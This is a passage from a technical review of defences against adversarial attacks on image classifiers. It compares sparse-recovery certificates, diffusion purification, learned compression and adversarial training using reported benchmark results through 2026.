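A better attack can always overturn results like these. A certificate cannot be overturned in this way, because it proves that no perturbation below a certain length changes the label of a given image. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, derived one for a classifier that works directly on a sparse code. They encode an image x as the list of coefficients z that solves

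minimise ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are learned atoms of length 1. A linear classifier then picks a label from z. If the atoms were orthonormal, the encoder would be soft thresholding at λ.

The certificate depends on how close the unused atoms are to entering the code. The leftover error is r = x − Dz. Its correlation with each atom in use is exactly λ in absolute value, and its correlation with any other atom is at most λ in absolute value. The slack of atom d is λ − |d·r|. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)th smallest slack, so all but s atoms have a slack of at least τₛ.

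For example, suppose an image has coefficients (1.2, −0.4, 0.05, 0.02) on four orthonormal atoms, and λ = 0.2. The code is (1.0, −0.2, 0, 0), the leftover is (0.2, −0.2, 0.05, 0.02), and the slacks are 0, 0, 0.15 and 0.18. With s = 2 the gap is 0.15, so an attacker would have to add 0.15 to the third coefficient before its atom entered the code.

The theorem guarantees that no perturbation of length ν changes the label if

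ν ≤ τₛ/2 and ν ≤ ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c.

Here ρ is the correct class's lead over the runner-up, c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, and ηₛ is the isometry constant of D at order s.

Both conditions follow from a geometric argument. The leftover r is the closest point to x in the set of all vectors whose correlation with every atom is at most λ. This set is convex, so when x moves by ν, r and Dz = x − r each move by at most ν. Each slack therefore shrinks by at most ν. If ν is smaller than the gap, the codes before and after the attack both lie within the same s atoms. The restricted isometry property then limits the change in z to ν/√(1 − ηₛ), and multiplying by c bounds the change in the lead. The same argument works with τₛ in place of τₛ/2.

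This is a better kind of guarantee than the recovery theorems offered because it concerns the label, holds against attackers who know everything about the encoder, and uses quantities computable for each image without assuming that the image is sparse. But the theorem does not guarantee that the encoder removes any of the attack. Its bound on the change in the code is never smaller than ν, so it only ensures that the code does not magnify the perturbation much.

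The theorem certifies only small radii, at most λ/2, because no slack can exceed λ. Sulam and colleagues tested λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3 on MNIST, which limits the radius to 0.10 and 0.15, respectively, for images scaled to a length of at most 1. Raising λ raises this limit but makes the code cruder and lowers accuracy. The researchers used 256 atoms for 784 pixels and trained the atoms to be nearly orthogonal, which keeps ηₛ small. Since ηₛ is generally intractable to compute, they used an upper bound based on the correlations between atoms.

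On 200 test images, the share of digits with both a correct label and a certificate was comparable to the share under randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs many evaluations per image and its guarantee holds only with high probability (99.99% in this test). The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation.

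They also prove a bound on how much the average loss under attack can differ between training images and new ones. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term is the maximum loss times √((d + 1)p/m), for d pixels, p atoms and m training images. With 784 pixels, 256 atoms and all 60,000 MNIST training images, the square root is about 1.8, so the bound exceeds the largest possible difference.

### Recovering the attack as well as the image

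Bafna and colleagues could find and subtract a perturbation because it changed few pixels. In 2022, Thaker and colleagues extended this idea to perturbations that change every pixel, by describing them with a dictionary of previous attacks. They write the attacked image as

y = Dₛcₛ + Dₐcₐ.

The columns of Dₛ are clean training images, with one block for each class. The columns of Dₐ are perturbations computed on training images, with one block for each combination of class and attack type (l1, l2 or l-infinity). For ten digits this makes 10 image blocks and 30 attack blocks, with up to 200 columns each. The method finds coefficients that explain y while minimising the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the blocks. This grouped version of basis pursuit favours few blocks but does not penalise using many columns within a block.

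The argument for such an attack dictionary relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU turns on or off, the gradient of the loss stays in a fixed low-dimensional space. The gradient at a new image should then be a linear combination of the gradients at training images in the same linear region, if there are any. This argument covers l2 attacks, since a one-step l2 perturbation is a rescaled gradient. It is less convincing for l-infinity attacks, which use only the signs of the gradient, because the signs of a sum need not be a linear combination of the signs of its parts.

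Recovery also requires the correct image block and the correct attack block to be distinguishable from the others. The theorem requires the columns of these two blocks to cover the space they jointly span well enough that every direction in it is closer to one of those columns than any column from another block is to the space. The images and the perturbations must also share no direction, or the split would be ambiguous, as it was for the comb of equally spaced spikes.

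When that last requirement fails, the class may still be identifiable from the perturbation itself. For example, an attack that lowers the score of the digit 3 resembles other attacks on 3s. This works only if the attacker computes the perturbation in the expected way.

Thaker and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on photographs of 38 people's faces under varying light. The faces suit the model because pictures of one person lie near a low-dimensional subspace. The table gives the network's accuracy on attacked images, the accuracy of the class read off from the image blocks, the network's accuracy on recovered images, and how often the method identified the attack type correctly.

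| Images and attack | Network | Class from blocks | Network on recovered image | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, l-infinity 0.02 | 15.1% | 97% | 93% | 52% |
| Faces, l2 0.75 | 4.2% | 96% | 87% | 76% |
| Faces, l1 15 | 53.7% | 96% | 93% | 39% |
| Digits, l-infinity 0.3 | 0.03% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Digits, l2 2.0 | 44.1% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 46% |
| Digits, l1 10 | 42.0% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 36.6% |

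Identifying the attack was much harder than classifying the image. For l1 attacks, the method did barely better than guessing among the three types, which would be right a third of the time. It evidently does not need the right type to find the right class. The attack dictionary still helped. Without it, classification using the digit blocks was 54%, 76% and 75% accurate under the same three attacks. The method also worked against attack algorithms missing from its dictionary, with accuracies of 74–87% on digits.

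The attacks appear to have targeted only the network. An attacker who also targeted the recovery step could look for a perturbation that resembles images or attacks from another class. These results don't measure how well the method would resist such an attack.

### Sparse principal components

Another recent defence uses patterns that are themselves sparse. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compared ordinary principal component analysis with a sparse version. Both describe an image by its correlations with 100 to 200 patterns learned from the training set. An ordinary pattern usually involves every pixel, while a sparse one in the paper's MNIST tests involves about 5% of them, or 39 of 784.

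If W is the matrix of patterns and a two-class linear classifier has weights u, the whole system is a linear classifier with weights Wᵀu. An l-infinity attacker can change its score by at most ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, by the formula that Marzi and colleagues used. The label is therefore safe exactly up to

ε = m/‖Wᵀu‖₁,

where m is the score's distance from the decision boundary. For an l2 attack, the Euclidean length of Wᵀu takes the place of the l1 norm.

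Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse patterns make these norms smaller, which is plausible for l-infinity attacks. A pattern of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an l1 norm of 28, while one spread over 39 pixels has a norm of about 6.2. An attack with a budget of 0.1 can therefore change the sparse pattern's output by 0.62, compared with 2.8 for the other pattern. But the image's own contribution can shrink as well. On a uniform grey image of brightness 0.5, the outputs are 3.1 for the sparse pattern and 14 for the other, each five times the change caused by the attack. Sparsity increases the certified radius only if m shrinks proportionally less than the norms, and they acknowledge that their theory does not guarantee this.

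The l2 version of the argument fails as stated. In their formulation, every pattern has length 1 in both methods, so the worst-case amplification of W is at least 1. Ordinary components reach this minimum because they are orthogonal to each other. Sparse components, which need not be orthogonal, can only match or exceed it.

In the experiments, a small network with two hidden layers replaced the linear classifier, so the exact certificates do not apply to it. Because the projection is linear and passes on exact gradients, the standard attacks were already adaptive. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the fast gradient sign method cut accuracy to below 80% with ordinary components, while accuracy with sparse components stayed above 95%. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was still about 70% with sparse components but close to random guessing with ordinary ones. The difference was larger under iterative attacks. Sparse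 components also did better in tests that distinguished greyscale aeroplanes from frogs, although their advantage was only slight under an attack that did not use gradients.

This is good evidence that sparse components are more robust than ordinary ones on simple images. Steunou and colleagues did not test a network that receives the raw pixels, so their results do not show how much either kind of component gains over one. Their largest l2 budget also seems to have been 0.2, far below the average length of about 3 that Xu and colleagues measured for Carlini–Wagner perturbations on MNIST.

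### Diffusion models in place of sparsity

Basis pursuit looks for an image that is close to the received one and also sparse. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, write the general problem as

minimise ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²) + λR(x) over all images x,

where y is the attacked image and R(x) is a penalty that is large for unnatural images. If R(x) is the sum of the absolute DCT coefficients, the solution is soft thresholding again. Sparsity is only a rough description of a natural image, however, since most pictures made of a few random cosines look nothing like photographs. Diffusion models provide a description learned from a large collection of images.

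A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove Gaussian noise of various strengths from images. It generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which uses such a model to clean attacked images. DiffPure adds a chosen amount of noise to the attacked image, uses the model to remove the noise in many small steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

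Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation but weak enough to preserve the content of the image. With too much noise, according to *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), the image can drift towards a different class, and the model then produces a clean image of the wrong class.

The theoretical support for DiffPure is a theorem that noisy clean images and noisy attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. An l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. If the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every value, which obscures much of the picture, someone who knew the clean image and the perturbation could still tell, 96% of the time, whether the noisy image contained the perturbation. Moderate noise therefore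 does not erase the attack, and the protection depends on how the denoising network responds to what is left.

### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

DiffPure's originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29% according to *ADBM* (2024), or 70.64% according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The same defence scored 51.13% under the evaluation that Lee and Kim recommended in 2023, and 45.83% under the attack introduced in *ADBM*. An attacker needs the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, but computing it takes more memory than is usually available, so early evaluations used approximations that weakened the attacks.

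The simplest approximation, BPDA with the identity function, works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to diffusion purifiers making substantial changes even to clean images, whereas JPEG and blurring stay close to the identity. In the comparison tables in Wesego and Rooshenas, DiffPure has a robust accuracy of 81.4% under BPDA with averaged gradients, but 51.3% under projected gradient descent with averaged gradients.

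DiffPure also benefits from its random noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed this advantage by giving the attacker the random draws. The study concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to evade the most effective attack directions and cannot purify perturbations. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* fit this account, since purification mostly smoothed or redirected perturbations and restored the original response in fewer places. A real defender can keep the draws secret, so the randomness helps somewhat, but an attacker can average over it.

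The most damaging result comes from DiffBreak, an attack that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu published in 2025. It builds low-frequency perturbations and limits them by perceptual similarity rather than by the change to each pixel. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran it against a variant of DiffPure, on 64 images in each of three trials, robust accuracy was 0%. This figure cannot be compared with the 45.83% because the attack limits perturbations differently. It still shows that a learned model of images can be vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, as cosine filters are.

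Their own method, TARO, solves the minimisation problem above step by step. It combines denoised versions of the image at several noise levels, taking the broad structure from the noisiest and the detail from the least noisy. A version with a learned model of perturbations kept 90.1% accuracy under the DiffBreak attack. Such figures can be too high when the attack is weak. The plain version with two noise levels had a robust accuracy of 88.3% when the attack approximated the gradient with a single step, but 71.1% on 128 images when a stronger set of attacks followed the whole optimisation. The version with the perturbation model lost almost no accuracy in that stronger test, scoring 87.5%.

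All of these methods are slow compared with a cosine transform. Nguyen and colleagues found that Lee and Kim's improved purifier took 47 seconds per ImageNet image on a modern graphics processor. Nguyen's method adds more noise but takes far fewer steps, and needs about one second per image. It reached 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255.

### Compression that invents plausible detail

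Learned image compression is a way to use a model of natural images with less computation. One network reduces the image to a short code, and another rebuilds the image from that code. Some of these models are trained only to keep the error small, which tends to give blurred or artificial-looking pictures. Others are also trained for realism, and fill in plausible detail that the code does not contain, such as the texture of leaves.

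*Keep It Real* compares the two using CRDR, a compression model with an adjustable level of realism. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after compression, under projected gradient descent with exact gradients and a budget of 4/255.

| CRDR setting | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| High realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

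Realistic reconstructions were harder to attack at every number of attack steps. Part of the difference existed before the attack, because the classifier is more accurate on natural-looking images. But the high-realism setting also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, 31% compared with 17%. The same attack left 0.3% with JPEG.

Another model in the study, a compression model called Hyperprior, shows that exact gradients can be misleading. With Hyperprior in front of it, the classifier kept 79% accuracy even after 400 attack steps. Accuracy was just as high when random numbers replaced Hyperprior's gradient, so the gradient had been useless to the attacker. An attack using the gradient of a network trained to imitate Hyperprior reduced accuracy to 1%. CRDR passed this check at a budget of 4/255, where exact gradients lowered accuracy more than gradients from an imitation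 did.

When these attacks targeted realistic compression, the perturbations were concentrated along the edges of objects, much as perturbations against cosine filters shift to low frequencies.

CRDR's 36% accuracy against ten-step attacks is close to the figures published for diffusion purifiers at the same budget, 39% for DiffPure and 42% for Lee and Kim's version. The diffusion figures also come from ten-step attacks, and the longer attacks nearly halved CRDR's accuracy. *Keep It Real* describes diffusion purifiers as requiring too much computation to evaluate at scale, but in a small test with a budget of 8/255, its attack reduced the accuracy of Lee and Kim's version to about 20%.

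## Comparison with adversarial training, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training, the main alternative to cleaning the image, trains the classifier on attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version. The most robust networks of 2026 still use it or a close variant.

### The objective and one training step

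Write L(θ, x) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x, measured against the correct label. Ordinary training looks for weights that make this loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the loss after the worst perturbation the attacker can afford:

minimise over θ the average over x of [ max L(θ, x + e) over all e within the budget ].

The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimization outside them. The same objective applies to l0, l2 and l-infinity budgets because only the set of allowed perturbations changes.

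For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. If the correct label leads by m on the clean image, the worst l-infinity perturbation cuts that lead to m − ε‖w‖₁, a formula Marzi and colleagues used. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two classifiers both lead by 1, but their weights have l1 norms of 5 and 20. After the perturbation, the first still leads by 0.5, while the second misclassifies the image. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small l1 norm, which tend to be sparse.

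A neural network has no such formula, so the defender runs an attack during training. One step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run projected gradient descent on the current network to raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and update the weights as in ordinary training.

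The last step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds here, because ReLU networks have kinks and the attack is approximate. The loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training also depends on the attack coming close to the maximum loss. To check whether it did, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Networks trained with a large perturbation budget against a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, adapted to that attack and had no robustness to projected gradient descent.

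Network size also affected the results of adversarial training. Small networks trained against a strong attack gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, a wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy after adversarial training was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

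### CAD's comparison

*Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* is the only recovery paper that directly compares sparse recovery with adversarial training. Gupta and colleagues compare CAD, which picks a recovery routine for each image, with the published CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | CAD | Adversarial training, as CAD's table lists it |
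|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 75.3% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner l2 | 75.5% | 46.8% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has very low accuracy on colour images, but the two columns come from different kinds of attack. Gupta and colleagues computed the attacks in the first column on the bare classifier and then cleaned the images, so these attacks were non-adaptive, meaning they did not take the defence into account. Mądry and colleagues computed the attacks in the second column on the adversarially trained network. That network is the whole defence, so their attacks were adaptive.

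Mądry and colleagues also ran a test closer to CAD's. They computed attacks on a copy of the network trained only on clean images, then tested the adversarially trained network on the resulting images. Its accuracy was 85.6% under the fast gradient sign method and 86.0% under projected gradient descent, both about ten points above CAD. The two tests still differ, because CAD's attacker knew the weights of the classifier behind the cleaning step, while this attacker knew only a related network and used 7 steps instead of 40. CAD's results also have a margin of error of about five points because they come from a sample of 250 images. Even so, CAD's 30-point lead disappears when neither attack takes the defence into account.

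A second problem with the last row is that it compares two different attacks as well as two defences. Mądry and colleagues obtained the 46.8% by maximising Carlini and Wagner's loss function with projected gradient descent under the l-infinity budget of 8, not by running Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack.

Gupta and colleagues noticed such a mismatch for another defence in their table, collaborative multi-task training. They point out that its developers made the test easier by using attacks from a different network, but do not apply the same caution to their own figures.

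On MNIST, CAD did not consistently outperform adversarial training. Its accuracy under the fast gradient sign method was 93.9%, compared with 95.6% for adversarial training, although only the adversarial training figure comes from an adaptive attack.

CAD's 76.0% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because an adaptive attacker can always reuse the non-adaptive perturbation. The 45.8% is also an upper limit, but later tests have lowered it only slightly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists 44.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four strong attacks.

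### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would use the same images, budget and architecture for both defences, and would attack each complete system. Adversarial training gains a lot from a large network, so a test on a small one understates how well it works.

The sparse coding front end, which reduces each image patch to the signs of a few coefficients, comes closest to meeting these conditions. Bakiskan and colleagues used a ResNet-32 for both defences because strong attacks on a larger network would have taken too much computation. They also adapted the attack to the front end. The front end did worse than adversarial training under the l-infinity attack, but better under the l2 and l1 attacks and on clean images.

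TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was also tested. It minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty for how much an attack can change the network's predictions, and a weight β sets the balance between the two. Its accuracy was 75.2% on clean images, 42.9% under l-infinity attacks, 51.4% under l2 attacks and 21.2% under l1 attacks, so it hardly changed the comparison.

If the attacker can choose among these three budgets for each image, the front end's accuracy is at most 37.3%, its worst single result, and standard adversarial training's is at most 20.0%. The front end looks better when the defender can't predict the type of attack. But both adversarially trained networks were trained only against l-infinity attacks, and a defender who expected l1 attacks could include them in training.

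The front end's figures are also less certain, because its code changes in jumps, which makes attacks harder to run. ZOO, one of the attacks in the study, estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. It succeeded on every image against both adversarially trained networks but on only 7% of images against the front end. Bakiskan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the front end is secure, since a one-pixel change is usually too small to alter its code.

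The RobustBench leaderboard cannot be used to compare most recovery defences with adversarial training because its rules exclude them. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the system much more robust. The rules exclude CAD, which uses randomness and an optimisation loop, and diffusion purifiers, which add random noise.

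However, some recovery defences could qualify after a small change. Basis pursuit against l2 attacks and CAD's default routine both amount to thresholding, which has no loop or randomness and passes on usable gradients. Someone could submit either with a suitably trained network, but none of the 98 defended networks in the CIFAR-10 l-infinity ranking works this way.

### Results up to 2026

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2017. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, taken from RobustBench and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). A WideResNet is a convolutional network with wide layers. A vision transformer (ViT) splits the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other.

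| Budget | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | ViT-L/2, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| l2, 0.5 | ViT-L/2, 2025 | 97.0% | 86.1% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the WideResNet-94-16 was still first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The vision transformer does slightly better but is not ranked.

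Much of the progress came from more training images. The WideResNet-94-16 used 300 million synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by training a smaller transformer on different mixtures of real and diffusion-generated images. With only the real CIFAR-10 training set, it reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%.

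Diffusion models have helped adversarial training, perhaps more than they have helped image cleaning. The robust accuracy of DiffPure, a diffusion-based cleaning method, fell to about 46% on CIFAR-10 under a stronger attack, and the higher figures for some newer cleaning methods come from small tests.

ImageNet is harder, and the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard was about 60% in mid-2024 with a budget of 4/255. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks examined in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack.

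### Adversarial training against l0 attacks

To train against l0 attacks, the defender runs an attack that changes at most t pixels of each training image. In principle, projected gradient descent can do this by keeping the t largest changes after each step and setting the others to zero. Iterative hard thresholding uses the same rule to estimate which pixels an attacker altered.

This simple version tends to settle on the wrong pixels. Suppose it has raised one pixel by 0.8, but changing an unselected pixel would work better. The unselected pixel starts again from zero in every round and gains perhaps 0.1 before the next selection, so it never overtakes the first. Sparse-PGD, an attack used for adversarial training under l0 budgets, avoids this by updating the choice of pixels separately from the size of the changes.

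Adversarial training is harder to compare with sparse recovery under l0 attacks because RobustBench offers no standard l0 score. Croce and colleagues began the benchmark with l-infinity attacks, l2 attacks and common image corruptions. Gupta and colleagues compared defences under JSMA, an l0 attack, but included no adversarially trained network. With 20 altered pixels on MNIST, they list 94.9% for CAD and 90.8% for the sparse Fourier defence.

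Those figures come from non-adaptive attacks. Under an adaptive attack, the sparse Fourier defence hardly raised the number of pixels the attacker had to alter. A network trained against l0 attacks would be the better defence on digits if it raised that number even noticeably.

The l1 results of Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that training against l-infinity attacks protects poorly against l0 attacks. An l1 budget of 30 lets an attacker take 30 colour values from zero to full brightness, so it is the closest of their three budgets to l0, and adversarial training did worst under it.

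### Accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training is known to reduce accuracy on clean images, and Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer CAD. Papers on robust networks rarely report the size of this loss because they don't give the same network's clean accuracy after ordinary training. Bunzel collected those accuracies for nearly all of the 186 adversarially trained networks then on RobustBench.

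| Images and budget | Average change in clean accuracy | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related architecture for about half of the networks, and the last column leaves those networks out. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and the loss on it was about twice as large.

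Cleaning steps cause a similar loss of accuracy on clean images, from about three points for soft thresholding of wavelets to about ten for total variation minimisation. CAD's loss is unclear because Gupta and colleagues don't report their network's accuracy without compression. CAD's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images is 84.4%, below the 87.3% they list for adversarial training.

The best recent networks have also closed much of the gap in clean accuracy. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard reaches 94.8% on clean images and 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained transformer reaches 95.8% and 75.0%. The transformer has a different architecture and trained on far more images, so these figures do not show that it became robust without losing clean accuracy. Still, a user who wants a robust CIFAR-10 classifier no longer has to accept 87% accuracy on clean images.

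Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can also recover clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that does this, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

### Computation and use with an existing classifier

Adversarial training needs far more computation than standard training. With seven attack steps, each update takes eight forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes this as a major obstacle to using larger networks and more data.

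Recent records also required very long training runs. Wu and colleagues trained their best transformer for 10,000 epochs, with ten attack steps per update, on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. If one epoch covers 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, their reported speed implies about 43 hours of training. A smaller transformer reached 71.3% robust accuracy in 2,000 epochs, or under three hours on the same cluster by the same estimate. The best transformer's robust accuracy was 3.7 points higher, but its training took about 16 times as long. Gupta and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 50 ordinary epochs.

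After training, the recovery defence is the one that needs extra computation, because it has to clean every image before classifying it. An adversarially trained network classifies an image exactly as an ordinary network of the same size does. Gupta and colleagues give no running times for CAD. If a defender replaced CAD's solvers with thresholding, cleaning a CIFAR-10 image would take on the order of 30,000 operations, while a WideResNet-70-16 takes about 39 billion to classify it. Diffusion purifiers remain much slower, at a second or more per ImageNet image.

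The most robust networks are large, so a defender who has to run a small classifier on a cheap device may not be able to use them. That defender could find a thresholding step attractive if it withstood adaptive attacks.

In principle, cleaning steps have a clear practical advantage because they can be added in front of a classifier that the defender can't retrain. The recovery defences mostly lose this advantage because they rely on networks trained on compressed images. Only the simpler filters and the repair of patches on photographs worked with an unchanged network.

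Adversarial training can't protect an already trained classifier without training it further, but for standard image datasets the defender can often download a robust replacement. Croce and colleagues provide many of the networks from their leaderboard, which users can load with a few lines of code.

### Changes that the network did not train against

A network trained against one type of attack is not equally robust to others. The l1 results of Bakiskan and colleagues and the low-frequency attacks of Sharma and colleagues are two examples.

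Fog gives a similar result without an attacker. Croce and colleagues added severe artificial fog, which mostly changes the low frequencies of an image, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Across all the kinds of corruption in the test collection, including noise and blur, adversarial training improved accuracy on average.

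Sparse recovery is unlikely to make up for this weakness. A cleaning step that keeps the largest cosine coefficients also keeps most of the fog, for the same reason that it lets low-frequency perturbations through. Sparse recovery might help more with changes that were absent from training and are sparse in pixels or high in frequency, but nobody appears to have tested it together with adversarial training against an adaptive attack.

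### Adding sparsity to an adversarially trained network

Combinations of sparse recovery and adversarial training have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that many defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. Combining the two still seems natural, since sparse recovery limits what reaches the classifier and adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to what remains.

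They explain that the added defence can undermine adversarial training. If it hides the gradient, the attack used during training fails to find adversarial examples. The network then trains on images that are hardly adversarial and never becomes robust, although its accuracy looks high when tested after training with the same weak attack. They found this problem in defences including ME-Net, a cleaning step that rebuilds the image by matrix estimation.

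The k-winners-take-all defense applies hard thresholding inside the network, keeping the largest outputs in each layer and setting the rest to zero. The resulting jumps were meant to disrupt gradient attacks. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this change to 0.16%. The three best ResNet-18 networks on the same leaderboard, which do not use this change, reach between 51% and 56%.

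MeanSparse, from 2024, avoids the training problem by modifying a network that has already finished adversarial training. If an internal feature (the output of a unit inside the network) is close to its average value for a given image, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This is hard thresholding of the differences from the average. If a feature averages 2 and the threshold is 0.3, a value of 2.1 becomes 2, while 2.8 stays at 2.8. The idea is that small variations around the average contribute little to correct classification but carry much of the perturbation.

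MeanSparse lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points or less on three CIFAR networks. It also appeared to set new records for robust accuracy. This table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, from the RobustBench rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Adversarially trained network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, gradient attack using BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
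| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add between one and two points. When the attacker used BPDA, which substitutes a simpler function's derivative for the real one, the gain disappeared and all three networks did slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it. The thresholding probably explains this. While a feature stays close to its average, its output is constant and its derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't show an ordinary attack that a larger change would get past the threshold. The drops of 0.4 and 0.6 points may be too small to reflect real harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

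On ImageNet, the reported gain was from 59.56% to 59.64%. If the test used 5,000 images, as in RobustBench's example command, this is a difference of four images.

In July 2026, Bunzel still cited the higher accuracy figure, 75.28%, for the MeanSparse network and named it the most robust on CIFAR-10, although its best known robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 73.10%.
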